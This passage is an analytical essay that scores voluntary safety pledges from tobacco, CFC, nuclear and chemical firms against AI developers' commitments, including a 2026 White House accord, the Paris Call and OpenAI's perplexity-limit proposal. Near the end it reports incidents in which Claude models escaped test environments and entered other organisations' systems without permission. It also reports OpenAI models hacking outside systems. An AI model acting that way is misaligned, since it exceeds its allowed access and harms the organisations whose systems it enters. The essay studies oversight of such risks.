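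Both companies' objections were respectable, and an observer in 2024 could not have determined their motives from the letters alone. A company's later conduct is better evidence. Anthropic named the changes it wanted and moved towards support when it got some of them. OpenAI's preference for federal regulation would have been more convincing if it had pressed for a binding federal law. Instead, in March 2025 it asked the White House for a voluntary partnership that would shield companies from state rules. This counts against OpenAI, although it might have judged that the new administration would accept nothing stronger.

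Support for a law can be as self-interested as opposition. A company with a large compliance department may welcome rules that smaller competitors cannot afford, and one that sells a substitute may want the original product banned. Revenue thresholds like those in the state AI laws reduce the danger to small companies, but the largest developers could still shape the technical standards around tests they already run.

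Philip Morris, for example, backed the 2009 law that let the Food and Drug Administration regulate cigarettes, while its main American competitors, R.J. Reynolds and Lorillard, opposed it. Limits on advertising and new products make it harder for smokers to discover another brand, which helps the company that already sells the most. Critics called the bill the "Marlboro Monopoly Act". Even so, the law let the agency demand information about ingredients, inspect factories and keep new cigarettes off the market, regardless of Philip Morris's motives for supporting it.

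## Scoring pledges on what was known when they were made

A regulator who must decide this month whether to shelve a rule can't wait for the lawsuit that brings out a company's memos. The tests are useful to that regulator only if they work on the day of the pledge, so a scorecard built from them should leave out everything learned later. Each test gets one of four scores:

- Met, if the pledge, or a law already in force, contains what the test asks for.
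- Partly met, if it contains some of this or leaves the firm a way round it.
- Not met, if the pledge is silent or provides the opposite. Silence counts as a failure because the firm wrote the text and could have filled the gap.
- Not knowable then, if the answer depended on facts hidden from outsiders, such as the firm's own estimate of the danger.

People find it hard to set aside an outcome they already know. In *Hindsight ≠ Foresight* (1975), the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave people the same short account of a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal in 1814 and asked how likely each of four outcomes had been. Readers who did not know the result gave a British victory about a 34 per cent chance, while those who had been told that the British won gave it 57 per cent.

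Hindsight makes the cigarette companies' 1954 promise especially hard to score. In 1954, outsiders could see that the companies had promised reputable scientists and a disinterested board, but not that company scientists would help pick the board. The promise therefore gets "partly met" for its researchers, which seems too generous now. But if scorers lowered that score because of documents that surfaced in the 1990s, the scorecard would seem to predict every failure, and nobody could tell whether the tests work.

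### Six past pledges

In the table, "unknown" means not knowable then, and a dash means that the pledge promised no research.

| Pledge | Cost | Researchers | Publication | Interim protection | Stopping condition | Checking | Sanction | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cigarette makers, 1954 | Not met | Partly | Not met | Not met | Not met | Not met | Not met | Good scientists, but nothing had to follow if they found harm |
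| DuPont on CFCs, 1975 | Unknown | Partly | Not met | Not met | Partly | Not met | Not met | Named the product and the harm, but not whose evidence counted |
| Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, 1979 | Partly | – | Not met | Partly | Not met | Partly | Unknown | Inspectors from outside the plant, but no tried penalty |
| Responsible Care, 1989 | Not met | – | Partly | Partly | Not met | Not met | Partly | Companies set their own targets and assessed themselves |
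| Anthropic, September 2023 | Unknown | Not met | Partly | Met | Partly | Not met | Not met | Safeguards had to come before capabilities, but Anthropic was the judge |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | Partly | Not met | Partly | Partly | Not met | Partly | Not met | More reporting and some outside review, but no general duty to pause |

Some of these scores are debatable. The cost of DuPont's promise and of Anthropic's first policy is unknown because outsiders could not see how likely each firm thought it was that it would have to stop. Responsible Care gets half credit for publication because federal law already made American factories report their toxic emissions. It gets half credit for its sanction because the association could expel members, though nobody knew whether it would. California's frontier AI law was in force by February 2026, but Anthropic had kept its own policy outside the framework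 that the law covers.

The rows are worth reading one by one because the total scores are not very informative. If "met" counts as one point and "partly" as half a point, both versions of Anthropic's policy get 2 points, although the second no longer included the promise that many readers cared about most. The nuclear institute and Responsible Care tie at 1.5, although the institute probably made plants safer and Responsible Care did not reduce pollution.

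### What a scorer would have got wrong

A scorer in 1979 would have underrated the nuclear institute, because nobody could have been sure at the launch that insurers and company boards would act on its ratings. But the mistake would have done little harm, because a government that distrusted the institute would have kept its own inspectors at work, as the American government did.

The low score for DuPont would have correctly predicted the company's conduct for the next 13 years, but not its eventual decision to stop making CFCs. Membership in Responsible Care seems to have cut accidents sharply without reducing routine pollution, so any single score for the programme would be wrong about one of them.

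Ethyl's suspension of leaded petrol sales in 1925 would have caused the worst scoring error. At the end of that May's conference, a scorer would have given full marks for publicly funded researchers and for publication, and at least half a mark for interim protection. The total of at least 2.5 would have been higher than any score in the table. Sales resumed a year later, and no independent researchers did the follow-up studies. The pledge didn't specify what should happen if the evidence was still thin. A scorer could have noticed this at the time, but could easily have overlooked it after being impressed by everything else.

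Some tests reveal problems much earlier than others. Readers of the Frank Statement could see immediately that it contained no stopping condition, outside check or penalty. The weakness of its research programme took longer to show, since the director explained only in 1960 that his committee had not studied tobacco smoke. Limits on publication can stay hidden even longer, as with OpenAI's exit agreements, which forbade former staff to mention that the agreements existed.

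Nearly every pledge sets off the early warnings, so they do little to distinguish delaying firms from sincere ones. No pledge in the table fully meets the tests for stopping, checking or sanctions. Suppose 95 per cent of delaying firms and 85 per cent of sincere ones offer no sanction. Starting from even odds, a missing sanction raises the chance that a firm is delaying only to 53 per cent, while an offered sanction raises the chance that it is sincere to 75 per cent. A scorer should therefore give more weight to a sanction that a firm volunteers than to the lack of one.

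The fairest way to test the scorecard is to apply it to pledges whose outcome nobody knows yet. AI developers made three such pledges in the autumn of 2026.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, six companies signed a voluntary safety agreement at the White House. It is called both the White House Accord on Super Intelligence and the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. "Super intelligence" here is President Trump's preferred name for AI (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*). The signatories were Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of the chip maker Nvidia (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*).

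The text fills about a page, with a second for the signatures. Companies that train and deploy frontier models should set up four layers of control:

1. Internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and use, covering cyber, biological and chemical risks, and that keep models from hacking or entering other systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team that checks whether those controls work and whether the company fixes the problems it finds.
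3. An independent external auditor or evaluator who assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board that receives reports from everyone above and makes sure the company fixes the problems.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. They accepted that turning the measures into law might eventually make sense, but committed to them regardless.

Trump called the White House's safety agreement with major AI developers "morally binding". Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, reports that nobody announced a way to enforce it. Trump said that agencies including the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA would deal with misuse of the models, but he did not name the Federal Trade Commission, which can act against some broken pledges.

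The third layer is the most valuable, and it earns "partly met" for checking. Large banks have a similar structure, with risk managers, internal auditors and a board committee above them, but bank supervisors can also enter the bank and demand its records. Under the accord, the auditor reports to the board, and none of the four layers requires the company to publish the auditor's findings. A company that can replace its auditor also has some influence over what the auditor writes. Wheeler (2026) objects in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough* that the companies remain free to define the scope and scale of their own oversight.

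Trump told reporters it was "very hard" to have outsiders examine such complex models. METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic suggest that a small outside team can learn a good deal if the company cooperates.

The accord gets another "partly met" for interim protection, because the internal controls apply while models are being trained and used. It fails the other five tests. No finding would require a company to halt, the company's own staff study the danger, and a firm that wanted to delay could sign and give up little. The accord therefore scores 1 point, the same as DuPont's 1975 promise, although DuPont did say what it would stop making.

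An outsider also had reason for doubt that day. According to Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, the *New York Times* reported that same Tuesday that OpenAI's executives had brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. The second layer depends on executives listening to such warnings.

In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) considers the agreement a positive step in many ways but accepts that it leaves questions open. Six competitors now have the same four layers to build, and a later law could make those layers compulsory without starting from nothing. Zuckerberg and Amodei both called the agreement a start, but Trump's adviser David Sacks presented it as proof that the companies were "accepting responsibility",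 which sounds more like a reason to go no further.

Those two readings matter because the accord arrived while Congress was deadlocked. Duball describes it as a stopgap for federal legislation that Trump opposes. If legislators drop the FRONTIER Act because the companies have promised to police themselves, the accord will have worked as a delay tactic, whatever the signatories intended. A fair deadline for judging it would be 29 September 2027, by which time each company should be able to name its auditor and its board committee, and at least one should have published a finding that embarrassed it.

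### The Paris Call

Six weeks after the White House meeting, France persuaded a different group to sign the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, dated 9 November (Élysée, *Paris Call for AI safety and security*, 2026). Canada joined France, Bahrain, Finland, Norway and the Netherlands in signing (Nichols, *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*, 2026). Ten companies also signed, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral and Cohere. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not.

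The text, which the Dutch government also published as *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026), opens with the signatories' shared aim of making AI safe, useful and widely available. They agree that no state, company or international organisation can manage all the risks alone. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the companies promised mechanisms for shutting down their systems, outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents, but accepted no deadlines and no common limit on risk. The French safety group CeSIA said the document was too weak.

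The Paris Call does not meet the test for a stopping condition. A shutdown mechanism is worth having, because a company needs one to keep a promise to stop a system, but the companies have not named a finding that would make them use it. The Call partly meets the test for checking, though whoever decides when outside testing is "appropriate" can decide that it never is. It deserves half a point for publication, because other signatories will hear through the alerts about accidents that a company might prefer to keep quiet. It earns little for interim protection, because being able to shut a system down does not make it safer while it runs. It includes no penalty for companies that break their commitments.

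An outsider can't learn much about a company from its signature. Anthropic and Mistral both signed, though they came first and last of the nine companies in the Future of Life Institute's index that July.

The governments' signatures may matter more than the companies'. A ministry that has endorsed outside testing will find it slightly harder to oppose a law that requires it, and the Netherlands and Finland vote on European Union rules. If none of the six governments has made any of the promises a legal duty by the end of 2027, that hope will look misplaced.

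### OpenAI's proposed limits and Anthropic's reply

On 30 November Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed something closer to a stopping condition. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) reports that under their plan, developers would agree on a limit to how far AI may exceed human ability, and would pass it only after showing that their safeguards were adequate. A higher limit would then apply, with the same condition. Altman and Brockman added that they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control.

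Such limits need a scale. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. A model reads a passage and, before each word (strictly, each word or piece of a word), assigns a probability to the one that actually comes next. If those probabilities are p₁ to p_N, then

perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(−1/N)

If a model assigns three words probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, the product is 1/64 and the perplexity is 4. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely words. A better model has a lower perplexity, so a limit would be a minimum perplexity that developers agree not to go below without stronger safeguards.

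The measure is attractive because it gives a single number, takes little compute and tends to improve smoothly as developers train larger models, so they could anticipate reaching a limit. An outside body could run the test itself on text that no model was trained on.

Jared Kaplan of Anthropic answered on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's perplexity figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable, is easy to game, and would push developers towards more reinforcement learning.

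The last objection is the most serious. Developers first train a model to predict text, then use reinforcement learning to make it better at tasks such as writing software. The second stage can make a model far more capable without improving its predictions of ordinary text, which are what perplexity measures, so two models with the same perplexity could differ enormously in how well they break into computers. A limit on perplexity would restrain only the first stage, and developers could get around it as cigarette makers did with the tar test.

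Human performance also gives no natural threshold for perplexity. Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues, in *Language models are better than humans at next-token prediction* (2022), found that people did worse at this task than even quite small models of the time. AI passed human ability on this measure years ago, so developers would have to set each limit by comparing new models with older ones whose dangers they already understand.

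For now the proposal hardly scores, because OpenAI has invited others to agree on limits but has not promised to stop at a limit on its own. As with every developer's call for a joint pause, each company can say it is waiting for the rest. The proposal's structure is still the best of the three, because it includes a threshold fixed in advance and a condition for continuing, both of which the accord and the Paris Call lack. Adding a number, an outside judge and a date for the first test would make it a pledge that outsiders could score.

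Kaplan's reply deserves some credit too. Publishing the figures gave competitors information about Anthropic's models, and a company that wanted the idea dropped could have criticised the measure without publishing them. But objecting to the measure is also a respectable way to postpone a limit for ever. The reply will be easier to judge once it is clear whether Anthropic would accept a limit based on better tests, perhaps a combination of text prediction and performance on long tasks.

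### Famous failures and ordinary programmes

Historians write about the Frank Statement because it ended so badly, and this kind of selection can badly mislead anyone who draws lessons from such cases. If firms made 1,000 safety pledges and kept 700, and scholars studied 30 per cent of the broken ones and 1 per cent of the kept ones, they would write about 90 failures and seven successes. A reader of their books would conclude that firms break 93 per cent of pledges, when the true figure is 30 per cent.

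The same bias makes the tests look better than they are. Most of the famous failures lacked a stopping condition and a sanction, but hundreds of little-known successes may have lacked them too, and nobody has checked.

Voluntary environmental programmes are a less selective sample, because economists choose them for their data and compare members with similar firms outside. Darnall and Sides (2008), in *Assessing the Performance of Voluntary Environmental Programs*, pooled earlier studies and found that participants improved no more than non-participants, and if anything slightly less. Morgenstern and Pizer's *Reality Check* (2007) collected evaluations from the United States, Europe and Japan. Those programmes had some effect, but the typical reduction in energy use and greenhouse gas emissions was only around 5 per cent relative to what would have happened anyway.

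A broader survey, *Using Regulation as a Last Resort* (McCarthy and Morling, 2015), counted schemes instead of measuring emissions. It reviewed more than 150 voluntary schemes for the RSPB, a British bird conservation charity that also campaigns for stronger regulation. It checked whether enough firms joined, whether the targets were ambitious and whether the firms met them. More than 80 per cent of the schemes did poorly on at least one count. The total could be about that high even if most schemes passed each test, since a scheme with a 42 per cent chance of failing each of three independent tests would fail at least one about 80 per cent of the time.

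Meeting a target can overstate what a pledge achieved. In 1991 the US Environmental Protection Agency asked companies to cut their releases of 17 toxic chemicals by 33 per cent by 1992 and by 50 per cent by 1995. They reached the second target a year early. But the agency measured cuts from 1988, so the companies got credit for three years of cuts made before the request. Some of the chemicals also damaged the ozone layer and were already being phased out under the Montreal Protocol. Khanna and Damon (1999) credited the programme with a 28 per cent cut in the chemical industry's releases over its first years. Vidovic and Khanna (2007) studied a longer period and concluded that the decline mostly continued a trend already under way.

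These studies measure whether a programme reduced pollution, not whether its members were sincere, and few of them concern hazards that could kill thousands of people at once. Still, judging by their results, a 20 per cent chance that a voluntary programme will make a substantial difference seems a reasonable starting estimate, perhaps even a generous one. If a feature such as a real sanction is three times as common in programmes that work as in those that don't, finding it raises that chance to 43 per cent. That may justify trying the programme, but a regulator would be unwise to drop a rule in exchange for it.

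### Whether firms can learn the list

Firms can game a list of tests, as Rosenstock warned about signals in general. The White House accord contains many of the right words, including "independent", "external" and "audit", but does not specify who chooses the auditor.

But some of the tests are hard to satisfy without giving something up. If a solvent maker signs a contract that lets a university publish whatever it finds, the company's reasons for signing no longer matter much. A scorer should give full marks only for things the firm no longer controls, such as a signed publication right, money in an account it can't reopen, or a named judge it can't dismiss. General language about independence should get half marks at most.

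Scorers can also return a year later and score the firm's conduct. A firm may quickly copy the wording of a good pledge, but it will find it difficult to explain away a board committee that has never met. The second score should be reported alongside the first, because replacing the first would let hindsight affect how the original pledge is judged.

### Whether strict scoring rewards silence

Anthropic has attracted more criticism over its pause commitment than companies that never made one. A chief executive who sees this might well decide to promise nothing. Suppose a firm gains 3 units of goodwill by making an ambitious promise and loses 10 if it has to break it. With a 40 per cent chance of having to break the promise, the firm expects to lose 1 unit overall, so it doesn't make it.

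The remedy is to score silent firms too. A company that builds frontier models and has no stopping condition should get "not met", the same as one that published a bad condition. In the example, a 2-unit penalty for silence would make the ambitious promise the better choice, even though the firm may fail to keep it. The Future of Life Institute's index works roughly this way, since it grades all nine companies on the same indicators. Anthropic's framework still earned the best mark after the company weakened it.

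This doesn't completely remove the unfairness. Journalists will still find a broken promise more interesting than one that was never made, and staff who joined a company because of its promise have more reason to be angry than those who joined a rival that made none. Scorers can at least record open withdrawals separately from secret breaches, so that a firm that admits it promised too much scores better than one that pretends nothing has changed.

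### Predicted harm and measured harm

One objection is that it is unfair to judge AI developers by tests that come from tobacco, because the developers are making promises about a danger that may not exist. By 1954 researchers had already counted the extra lung cancers among smokers, whereas nobody has counted deaths from an AI system that escaped its developer's control, and some people think that danger will never arrive.

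CFCs are the better comparison because ozone loss was still a prediction when DuPont made its promise in 1975. The prediction was right, and waiting for measurements made the damage worse. The case shows that safety pledges have been made about hazards nobody could yet measure, although one correct forecast doesn't show that predicted hazards usually turn out to be real.

Some predicted AI hazards have also now occurred. Mascellino notes that Anthropic has reported four cases in which its Claude models reached the internet from test environments and entered other organisations' systems without permission, and that Meta and OpenAI have disclosed incidents of their own. These incidents fall far short of a catastrophe, but the first layer of the accord is supposed to prevent such events, and outsiders can count them from year to year.

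The objection does change how to apply two of the tests. Stopping conditions based on a model's capabilities, like Karnofsky's tripwires, will sometimes stop a model that would have been harmless, so a scorer shouldn't treat a corrected false alarm as a broken promise. It is also harder to decide how much interim protection is enough when estimates of the danger range from almost nothing to the end of civilisation, so reasonable firms will choose different levels.

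Uncertainty is a much weaker excuse for failing the other tests. A developer can let an outside evaluator publish, or accept a penalty for hiding a test result, without knowing whether the danger is real. If its managers are confident that their models are safe, they should expect both promises to do the company very little harm.
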